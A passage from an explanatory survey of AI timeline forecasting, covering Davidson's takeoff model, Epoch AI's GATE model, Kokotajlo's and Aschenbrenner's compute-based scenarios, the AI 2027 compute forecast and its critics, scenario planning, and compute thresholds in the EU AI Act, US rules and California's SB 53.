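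Because the figure for software is above 1, growth speeds up if AI does all the research. For example, λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32 have a ratio of 1.25. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 20 per cent if research input stays the same, and researchers would need 1.74 times the input to restore it. If AI does all the research, however, the doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input therefore doubles, and growth becomes about 6 per cent faster than before. With returns below 1, each doubling would slow growth instead.

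Davidson estimated about a 65 per cent chance of a temporary period of such acceleration with a roughly fixed stock of chips. This might not happen if research needs large experiments or training runs that take months, since adding AI researchers does not supply more chips or shorten a run. He still expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically all cognitive tasks, to follow AGI in less than a year.

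### How the gap affects the speed

Davidson first estimated how long the transition would take without any help from AI. The largest training run gains about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers are devoting a growing share of the world's chips to it, and about 0.4 a year afterwards. He assumed that the growing share would cover one order of magnitude of the gap. A four-order gap then leaves three orders to cover at 0.4 a year, which takes about eight years. A two-order gap leaves one, which takes two to three years. By the same arithmetic, a six-order gap takes about 12 years.

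The full simulation includes extra obstacles to investment and research, which lengthen the transition across four orders of magnitude from eight years to 12. AI's contribution to research and economic growth then shortens it to about five years.

A simpler calculation gives a similar speed-up. Let x be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, and suppose that without AI's help x falls at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time. It then takes 0.8 units to fall from 0.8 to zero. If AI's help raises the rate to 1/x, so that progress is twice as fast when half the tasks remain, the time is the integral of x from 0 to 0.8, or 0.32 units, which makes the transition 2.5 times as fast.

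To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median transition took 2.9 years, with a tenth taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because he rejected inputs that implied AI at the time could already have automated a noticeable part of the economy, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Many simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up research considerably by the time it could do 20 per cent of tasks across the economy.

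His own forecast also had a median of three years, but with a wider range, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. He thought the simulations left out sudden jumps in ability and ordinary delays in collecting data and deploying AI.

### The date of AGI

Different accounts of Davidson's work give his median date for AGI as 2040 or 2043. The median of his simulations is 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and a single run with his best-guess inputs gives 2044. That date becomes about five years earlier if developers can use extra inference compute to make up for a smaller training run, which probably explains the figure of 2040. The simulations give a 10 per cent chance of full automation before 2030 and at least a 10 per cent chance that it will not happen this century.

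Davidson took his training requirements from Cotra's distribution over the biological anchors. He raised them by one order of magnitude, because he thought AGI would be harder to train than transformative AI, and lowered the probability that training would need more computation than evolution used. With a different distribution centred on 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median transition shortened to 1.7 years. A low requirement shortens the transition because it leaves room for only a small gap, and because developers reach that gap while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can increase that share quickly.

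Open Philanthropy's summary compares Davidson's dates with those from Cotra's framework for three combinations of requirement and gap:

| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's framework | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10,000 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 1,000,000 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays the date by 19 years in Cotra's framework and by 12 in Davidson's. In the last row, AI can do 20 per cent of tasks at 10^33 FLOP and starts to speed up research long before developers reach 10^39. The comparison slightly understates the effect of Davidson's changes, because his dates are for full automation and Cotra's are for transformative AI, which is easier to achieve.

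He attributed about six years of the difference in the middle row to help from AI and two to faster growth in spending, partly offset by factors that delay AGI. Following Cotra, he made the cautious assumption that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, although most measurements suggested one to two years. He said that assuming faster doubling would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

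### Counterintuitive results and other criticisms

Davidson's model calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for AGI and the gap between that and the requirement for automating 20 per cent of tasks. A new estimate for the hardest tasks can therefore change the model's estimates for easy ones. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but still expects AI to do 20 per cent of tasks at 10^32. The gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the model also spreads out the requirements below 20 per cent. The requirement for automating 5 per cent of tasks falls from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, so investors in the model recognise AI's potential about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

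Changing the code to keep the lower thresholds fixed removes this effect and, in the same example, lengthens the transition from 8.6 to 11 years. Davidson's defence is that if tasks above the 20 per cent level are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. That is a sensible starting assumption, but it does not help someone whose new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks.

In Davidson's model, a slower transition surprisingly brings AGI closer. If the requirement for AGI stays at 10^36 FLOP, widening the gap between that requirement and the one for AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks lowers the second. Such AI then arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. Davidson presented this as a general trade-off between the speed of the transition and the date of AGI.

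Critics replied that whatever slows the transition might also delay AGI. If companies find it hard to fit AI into their work, for example, AI may also contribute less to research. The model gives a slower transition and a later date if a user widens the gap to seven orders of magnitude, makes human research tasks harder to replace, and removes the option of trading inference compute for training compute. Davidson's 10,000 simulations link some inputs, such as high training requirements and wide gaps. But his trade-off comes from changing the gap alone, so it holds only if whatever widens the gap has no other large effect on progress.

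Automation may also create new jobs for people, which a fixed list of tasks from 2020 leaves out. Davidson suggested including any new tasks in the requirement for AGI and assuming that unautomated work holds back the economy more. But the requirement then depends on which tasks exist when AGI arrives, which in turn depends on the speed of the transition that the model is supposed to predict.

Some critics objected to the assumption that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. Yudkowsky and others expected a new method to bring a sudden leap, perhaps like the one from ape to human ability. Davidson estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that a jump somewhere around human ability would be worth more than ten years of earlier progress. To allow for jumps, he added about 10 percentage points to his probability that the transition would take less than a year.

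There is also evidence for a slower transition, since AI took decades to go from human beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson answered that investment in those programs had grown more slowly, that their methods were older, and that AI had not helped to improve them. He also argued that the range of ability among people paid to do a job is narrower than the range between beginners and champions. These are good reasons to expect faster progress than in games, but they do not establish that three years is the right figure. Davidson accepted that the record in games might mean the gap was near the high end of his range of estimates.

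### GATE adds an economy

Epoch AI released its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE*, in March 2025. It keeps Davidson's gap and his feedback loop, but calculates investment differently. Davidson chose growth rates for spending before and after investors recognize AI's economic potential. In *GATE*, a hypothetical planner who controls the whole world economy sets investment by weighing spending on AI against current consumption.

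Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. It also divides compute between training new AI and running existing AI. It aims to maximise the benefit people get from consumption over time, discounting future benefits by 5 per cent per year. Investment in AI rises when the expected gains from automation justify consuming less today.

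Several features limit how fast the economy can grow in the model. Expanding the stock of chips quickly is disproportionately expensive, because new factories and specialised equipment take time to build. Chips also lose 30 per cent of their capacity each year through failure and obsolescence, and improvements in chips and algorithms slow as they approach assumed ceilings. Different kinds of work complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. In one of the paper's examples, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks would raise total labour output only 2.25-fold.

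Ben Golub, who reviewed *GATE*, described its main contribution as combining a compute-based model of AI, a model of automation, and a model of economic growth that also determines investment.

*GATE*'s default results are hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model immediately devotes 20 per cent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to developing AI. The model also projects economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027. That figure astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls it extremely unlikely to be correct.

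The planner overinvests partly because it knows exactly how much compute automation will require and captures all the benefits of research, whereas a real company shares them with its competitors. Epoch AI offers settings that make investors uncertain, reduce the apparent return on research, or prevent workers from moving to new jobs. *GATE* also overstates growth by letting software replace physical labour without robots, and understates it by omitting AI's effect on other technologies.

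### The inherited threshold

*GATE* uses a default of 10^36.5 FLOP for the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41, both taken from Cotra's report. Its estimate of the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks starts from Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Davidson also took his requirement from Cotra, and in his tests it affected the length of the transition more than any other input. Both models cover the path to the threshold in much more detail than Cotra's does, but neither provides new evidence that the brain-based threshold is right.

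*GATE* estimates that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the level it assumes for full automation. AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the start. By default, the gap between the point where this share begins to rise and full automation is 55 per cent of the 10.8 orders, or about 5.9. The share therefore begins to rise at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, and each tenfold increase then adds about 15 percentage points. The default settings also allow extra inference compute to substitute for a roughly 300-fold increase in training compute, so full automation becomes possible with a training run of about 10^34 FLOP.

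*GATE* also measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025, whereas Cotra's threshold assumes those of 2020, and the paper describes no conversion between the two units. If algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, five years of progress would lower the threshold by a factor of about 170. Effective compute growing tenfold a year would then reach the threshold a little over two years earlier.

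The *GATE* paper gives no median date for AGI, but applying the waiting-time formula to its inputs gives a rough estimate. The gap between 5 × 10^25 and 10^34 FLOP is 8.3 orders of magnitude, so constant tenfold growth a year from the start of 2025 would reach full automation in 2033. Under the same assumption, the lowest threshold in the range gives 2029 and the highest gives 2037. *GATE* itself would give different dates, because growth in its simulations depends on the planner's investment and on how much work AI has already taken over.

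## Scenarios written around compute figures, 2021 to 2025

While Davidson and Epoch AI put compute thresholds into economic models, other writers used compute figures to write scenarios about what AI could do in a particular year. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote two early examples in 2021 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, before he moved to OpenAI.

### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo imagined that every computer became a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) faster in 2016, with memory to match. Developers who used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar or GPT-3 could then have used about 10^35. He asked what they would have built by the end of 2020, and how likely it was that any of it would have been transformative.

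Kokotajlo suggested five projects:

- A version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain practises all 30,000 games in the online shop Steam, each for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft.
- A language model with 10^17 parameters splits tasks into parts and assigns them to copies of itself. Developers keep the teams of copies that perform best and produce variations on them.
- Researchers rerun evolution in a simulated world. Cotra's estimate for this was 10^41 FLOP, so they need to be a million times more efficient than nature, for instance by starting with large-brained animals and rewarding intelligence directly.
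- Engineers let a search program invent and improve designs, testing each one in a far more detailed simulation than they could otherwise afford.
- Neuroscientists scan a brain, simulate its neurons, fill in the unknown details at random and adjust the result over 100,000 generations.

He put the chance of transformative AI in this imaginary world at 90 per cent. His own reasoning led him to 99, but he lowered it to allow for other people's disagreement and for obstacles he had not thought of. Cotra's median estimate of the compute required was roughly 10^35 FLOP, so her answer would have been about 50 per cent.

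Kokotajlo calculated how a more cautious answer of 80 per cent would change Cotra's forecast. Raising the probability assigned to compute requirements below 10^35 FLOP from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies each part of that probability by 1.6. The cumulative probability shortly after 2040 therefore rises from 30 to 48 per cent, and the median moves from about 2050 to about 2040, with the forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms unchanged.

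Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied the brain simulation idea to a worm with 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's method, simulating 100 generations of 100 worms would cost about $3, yet Shah had not heard of anyone reproducing a worm's behaviour this way. He thought researchers would run out of compute while searching through the details they did not know how to specify. Kokotajlo replied that he needed a working mind, not a faithful copy of a brain. He considered brain simulation the least promising of the five projects but still gave it more than an even chance of success.

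Another reviewer complained that the essay's huge numbers of training steps had no known relation to abilities. That criticism applies to all five projects. Kokotajlo called the essay an intuition pump. It helps readers work out what they believe about 10^35 FLOP, but it contains no new measurement of what that much compute can do.

### Model sizes year by year

For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and continued this way to 2026. He based the trends on Cotra's report. In the near term, he expected compute prices and algorithms to improve about 50 per cent faster, but developers to be somewhat less willing to spend, than she did.

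| Year | Largest models | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About the size of GPT-3, but also trained on images and video | Chatbots are fun but erratic |
| 2023 | Half a trillion parameters, costing hundreds of millions of dollars | Start-ups launch many apps, most of which do not work |
| 2024 | Not much bigger, with at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a training run | Some of the failed apps start to work |
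| 2025 | Trillions of parameters | AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation |
| 2026 | Bigger models, trained for longer on more games | Assistants do economically valuable work |

Training a model with half a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Erdil and colleagues later gave the same compute figure for the largest training run at the start of 2025.

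Another forecaster who tried the format remarked in *What 2025 looks like* (2023) on how much attention Kokotajlo had paid to parameters and compute. Size matters most in the early years of Kokotajlo's story. From 2024, companies mostly improve models by refining them and letting them work for longer before they answer, so the later entries depend on guesses about new methods.

Scott Alexander, who helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, judged in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right in the earlier one. Two of the exceptions were AI's success at Diplomacy and American restrictions on chip exports to China, which both came in late 2022, well before the earlier scenario had predicted.

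### Counting orders of magnitude to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He counted the orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and argued that developers would add about as many again by the end of 2027.

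| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |
| Level of ability | From preschooler to smart high-schooler | To a PhD or an expert in the field |

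For training compute, Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by half an order of magnitude a year over the longer term. A training run two orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's would require a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and one three orders larger would require a cluster costing over $100 billion. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extended the trend to 2030, when the largest cluster would cost more than $1 trillion and use about 100 gigawatts of power.

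He also estimated that algorithms gain half an order of magnitude a year, based on Epoch AI's studies of image recognition and language models. Over four years, the two trends add up to four orders of magnitude, one fewer than his best guess. The total reaches five only if developers build the cluster costing over $100 billion, or if the count starts in 2022, when OpenAI finished the main part of GPT-4's training.

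Leopold Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers, letting it reason step by step, and giving it tools. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5 per cent of a set of tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20 per cent, and later improvements raised this to nearly 40 per cent.

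Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from longer reasoning. In 2024, models could use a few hundred tokens productively, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. A few million tokens would correspond to months. Experiments with the board game Hex suggested that increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude might be worth about three orders of magnitude more training compute. Erdil and colleagues' estimates would put the equivalent training increase at two to four orders of magnitude, if the techniques kept working over so large an increase in inference compute.

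### From equal steps to equal jumps

Even if the count is right, the forecast holds only if five more orders of magnitude improve AI as much as the last five did. As evidence that they will, Aschenbrenner cited OpenAI's finding that performance on coding problems improved predictably over a millionfold range of compute. He also noted that forecasters had greatly underestimated progress on a test of competition mathematics, where the best score rose from about 5 to 50 per cent within a year.

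Hoffmann's formula for loss supports only part of the assumption. When developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, increasing compute by five orders of magnitude removes about 83 per cent of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.50 would fall to about 0.09, and another five orders would bring it to about 0.015. The proportional improvement is the same each time, but the absolute improvement shrinks from 0.41 to 0.07. Nobody knows which measure better predicts whether a model can do research, and correcting the last small errors in prediction might require the most understanding.

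School ages are also a poor measure of ability. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams but could not manage a week-long project, which some of them can do. A person's abilities don't grow by the same amount every 14 years, so a second jump of the same size is hard to define.

Unhobbling also happened alongside the growth in compute. GPT-4, unlike the raw text predictor GPT-2, had extra training that made it a useful assistant, so comparing the two does not show how much of the difference came from effective compute. Aschenbrenner expected large gains from both sources to continue, but did not give unhobbling a definite value in orders of magnitude. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed the same difficulty in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, since forecasts of research progress are often expressed in effective compute and still need converting into abilities.

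Aschenbrenner's forecast implies a threshold of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, five orders of magnitude above GPT-4, if GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. At Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, that equals roughly 4 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's short-horizon anchor, at 10^31, is close to this figure, while Davidson's best guess of 10^36 is more than 20,000 times higher. Someone can therefore accept all of Aschenbrenner's growth figures and still reject 2027 because they expect useful training to require long-delayed feedback.

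He acknowledged large error bars. Developers were running out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and a cleaned-up copy of much of the internet contained about 30 trillion. He expected developers to find ways of learning more from limited data, but saw a real chance that progress would stall.

In an addendum, Aschenbrenner argued that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than over years. A forecaster might give each of the next ten orders a 10 per cent chance of containing the threshold. If effective compute grows by 1.25 orders a year, his best guess, each year has a 12.5 per cent chance of bringing AGI. If growth later slows to a quarter of an order a year, the annual chance drops to 2.5 per cent. He expected such a slowdown after the early 2030s, because spending cannot keep outgrowing the economy and chipmakers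 can specialise their chips for AI only once. AGI would then arrive either fairly soon or possibly much later.

### The compute in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo returned to the subject with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit that he directs. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, until its AI surpasses people at everything. It has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and one in which it slows down.

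In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) calculated how much compute OpenBrain could use to train each model. For Agent-1, he assumed that the world's AI chips were equal to 18 million H100s, that OpenBrain used 9 per cent of them and that 40 per cent of its share, or about 650,000 H100s, went to training. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, these chips would perform 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months.

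The table combines Dean's compute figures with abilities from the scenario. He gives the later milestones by quarter, so the last two rows match them to the models by date. The final column compares the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what it would be without AI's help.

| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Ability and date | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
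| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 | OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025 | |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | Early 2026: strong at coding, weak at long tasks | 1.5 times, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | January 2027: nearly as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 10^28 more | From March 2027: superhuman coder | 10 times in the second quarter |
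| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 10^28 more | Third quarter of 2027: superhuman AI researcher; fourth quarter: superintelligence | 50 times, then 2,000 |

Training compute grows twentyfold from Agent-0 to Agent-2. After that OpenBrain keeps training the same large model, and total training compute only doubles, from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP, so most of the progress in 2027 comes from better algorithms. A forecaster who watched only parameter counts would miss the arrival of superintelligence in this scenario. Dean expects the most capable model to shrink from the equivalent of 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any person's.

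### Where compute stops driving the story

Until the end of 2026, the main events in *AI 2027* follow from trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The fictional company OpenBrain builds larger data centres to train better models. China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, so its government pools the country's chips in one project and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027.

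Dean considered his forecasts of chip production and ownership fairly well informed. He expected the global stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold, as its share increased. If OpenBrain had half the chips he assumed, it would reach the same training compute about seven months later.

The scenario's events in 2027 depend much more on how far AI speeds up research. A speed of 10 in the table means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI. Dean's average speeds for the first three quarters of 2027 are 4, 10 and 50, which together give OpenBrain the equivalent of 16 years of progress at human speed in nine months. A speed of 2,000 in the last quarter would add another 500 years if there were still enough improvements to find, but AI 2027 predicts diminishing returns and eventually hard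 limits.

Compute still matters in 2027 because researchers need it for experiments. Dean projects that the share of OpenBrain's compute used for experiments will rise from 6 per cent in 2026 to 35 per cent at the end of 2027, though he calls this division a best guess. AI 2027 says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

The AI Futures Project also runs role-playing exercises in which participants act as governments and AI companies. The exercises start in April 2027 of the scenario, just after OpenBrain has built a superhuman coder, because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", according to the project's *About Us* page.

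### The dispute over the timeline model

The date of the superhuman coder comes from a separate model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. A superhuman coder is AI that does the coding in AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people do. One of the model's two methods uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate, here 80 per cent. The method starts from a horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland set it at 10 years.

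In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and Jurkovic had each put about 40 per cent probability on an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and about 40 per cent on a curve that grows faster than exponentially. Titotal objected that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential one, and that the forecasters had given little reason for the one they chose.

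An example shows how much the curve matters. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months, and that each later doubling either takes the same time or is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the horizon grows from 15 minutes as follows:

| | 1.5 months | 10 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5 months | After 50 months | After 81 months | Never |
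| Each doubling is 10% shorter | After 33 months | After 41 months | After 50 months |

If doubling times keep shrinking, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The starting point also matters little. Starting at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would delay a 10-year horizon by about 4 months, compared with 30 months if doubling times stayed constant. The forecast date therefore depends largely on the choice of curve rather than on what AI can do now.

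Titotal also criticised the inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic started every simulation at a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had wide error bars. They also took their doubling time from the recent pace of growth, which was faster than METR's long-term trend and might have been temporary. The model then brought the date forward again to allow for AI's help with research.

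Titotal found very little evidence that anyone had checked the model against past data, and showed that such a check could not settle which forecast was right. Two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the past measurements closely, but one implied an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations. They promised to correct most of them and offered titotal $500 in thanks. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that it had been reasonable to publish the model as it was.

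The critique shows that the model adds little support for 2027 beyond the judgement of the people who chose the curve. That date remains possible, since the data also fit curves that reach the threshold by then. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point.

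### What detail adds and what it costs

Every added detail makes a scenario less likely, because the probabilities multiply, as in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps. Even if each of ten developments has an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is 11 per cent. A vivid story can seem more believable than a bare claim that AGI will arrive by some date, even though the claim covers many more possible futures.

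The title *AI 2027* added to the confusion. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues attached a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A year with a probability of only 15 per cent can be the most likely, provided no other year has a higher probability.

Writing a detailed scenario forces the writer to check that its parts fit together. Once Dean had given OpenBrain a number of chips, he had to account for their cost and electricity use, which came to $100 billion in computing costs for 2027 and about 10 gigawatts of power by December. Kokotajlo found that writing his 2021 story made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". Concrete claims also make it easier to see later which parts of a forecast were wrong.

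A detailed scenario can also reveal disagreements that are not visible from a forecast date alone. Kokotajlo thought many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away had found *What 2026 looks like* plausible. His own median when he wrote it was about 2029, and in his unpublished draft of the next chapter, AI took over the world in 2027. He challenged those readers to name an ability that AI would need to speed up its own research but that the AI in his scenario did not have by 2026, even in a weak form.

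## Thresholds in scenario planning and in law, 2024 to 2026

*AI 2027* describes one chain of events with two endings. Governments and companies that want to know whether their plans would work in other futures need more scenarios. Planners produce these by varying a few uncertain features of the world, including compute thresholds. Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, to decide which AI developers have extra duties.

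### Combining strategic parameters

The research group Convergence Analysis began applying scenario planning to AI in 2024. Katzke (2024) explained the method for the group in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction). He argued that forecasting alone was too unreliable to plan around. By one analysis, predictions in a 2019 AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus did only slightly better than chance. In a later tournament, superforecasters and subject experts debated the risks of AI for months without reaching agreement.

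The method has four steps:

1. Choose the strategic parameters. These are uncertain features of the world that affect what a planner should do, such as the arrival date of transformative AI. They have nothing to do with the parameters of a neural network.
2. Give each parameter a few possible values and combine them. Each combination is a scenario.
3. Discard the implausible combinations.
4. Test plans against the remaining scenarios, by asking how a catastrophe could happen in each one and how people could avoid it.

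The economist Anton Korinek considered three dates for AGI: in about 5 years, in about 20 years, or no time soon. The AI company Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios. Studying them together shows that the date planners prefer can depend on the difficulty. Most planners would rather have 20 years to prepare than 5, but if AI is easy to make safe, they might prefer to have its benefits sooner.

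Katzke thought forecasting still had a role. If a plan works in some scenarios and fails in others, the planner needs to know which group is more likely.

### Too many combinations

Katzke estimated that people can reason through every combination of about four to six parameters at most. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, notes that ten parameters with five values each produce 5^10, or 9,765,625, scenarios. A planner who spent one minute on each would need more than 80 years of full-time work.

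Planners have reduced the number in several ways. The first two examples in the table below come from Katzke. The third comes from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which explains how officials wrote an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. In the fourth, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 parameters and kept 9, each with a yes-or-no answer.

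| Planners | Possible scenarios | How they reduced the number | Scenarios left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and Belfield, on EU competition law | 486 | Studied most parameters one at a time | None combined |
| Kilian and colleagues, on AI risk | 15,116,544 | Surveyed experts on 14 parameters and used a computer to find clusters in their answers | 4 |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 32 | Removed incoherent combinations, leaving 13, then asked experts to vote | 5 |
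| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | Discarded some combinations and merged similar ones | About 10 |

Studying parameters one at a time hides how they interact, while Kilian and colleagues' scenarios are only as good as the expert forecasts behind them. Katzke had turned to scenario planning because he distrusted such forecasts.

Discarding combinations works well because a single rule can remove many of them. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China in any world where AI has not automated AI research. That rule removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. The think tank also left out worlds with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible, but thought policymakers would learn more from scenarios with misuse. The share of scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely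 a bad outcome is.

Few of these planners' parameters are amounts of compute. One of the think tank's nine is whether anyone has released a downloadable model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Others describe abilities, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of the whole AI research process.

The UK government's 2026 scenarios also differ mainly in what AI can do by 2030. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in two of them, matches most people at most tasks in another two, and outperforms experts at virtually everything in the fifth. In one of the slower scenarios, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and limits the compute available after 2028. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against them.

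### Seven routes to transformative AI by 2035

Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* uses scenario planning to examine how transformative AI could arrive by 2035. Its scenarios differ mainly in whether compute scaling runs into a serious bottleneck, such as a shortage of data, money or power, and in whether AI starts to automate AI research.

| Scenario | Compute scaling | AI's help with AI research | Depends on continued compute scaling? |
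|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Continues | Not needed | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Stalls, then recovers as successful AI attracts money for more compute | Not needed | Yes |
| New Spark | Stalls | Keeps progress at its current pace | No |
| New Engine | Stalls | Speeds progress up | No |
| Dual Engine | Continues | Speeds progress up | Yes |
| Two others | Not the main driver | Not the main driver, as developers adopt a new approach to AI | No |

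A forecast based on physical compute fits the Straight Path best. In the New Spark and New Engine scenarios, transformative AI arrives by 2035 even though the largest training runs might never reach the forecaster's threshold. A threshold in effective compute could still work there, because it also counts better algorithms. Neither kind of threshold helps much in forecasting a new approach whose compute requirements nobody knows.

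The report's author favours none of the scenarios and argues that having so many plausible routes should make people more confident that transformative AI could arrive by 2035. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether seven plausible scenarios add up to a likely one. The answer depends on the probability of each, which the report does not give. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, their combined probability is 14 per cent if each has a 2 per cent chance, and 70 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. The author replied that a first attempt at a numerical model had been "wildly sensitive to small changes" in its inputs.

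### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators, unlike forecasters, only need a rule for choosing which models deserve extra scrutiny. The rule can be useful even if nothing special happens at the exact threshold they choose.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same label to models below the threshold. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from the last days of the Biden administration, also used 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends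 in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration abandoned those rules in May 2025.

California adopted the same number in its law SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the count includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of training done after the main run. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that cross the compute threshold and also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

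| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Nothing, since the order no longer applies |
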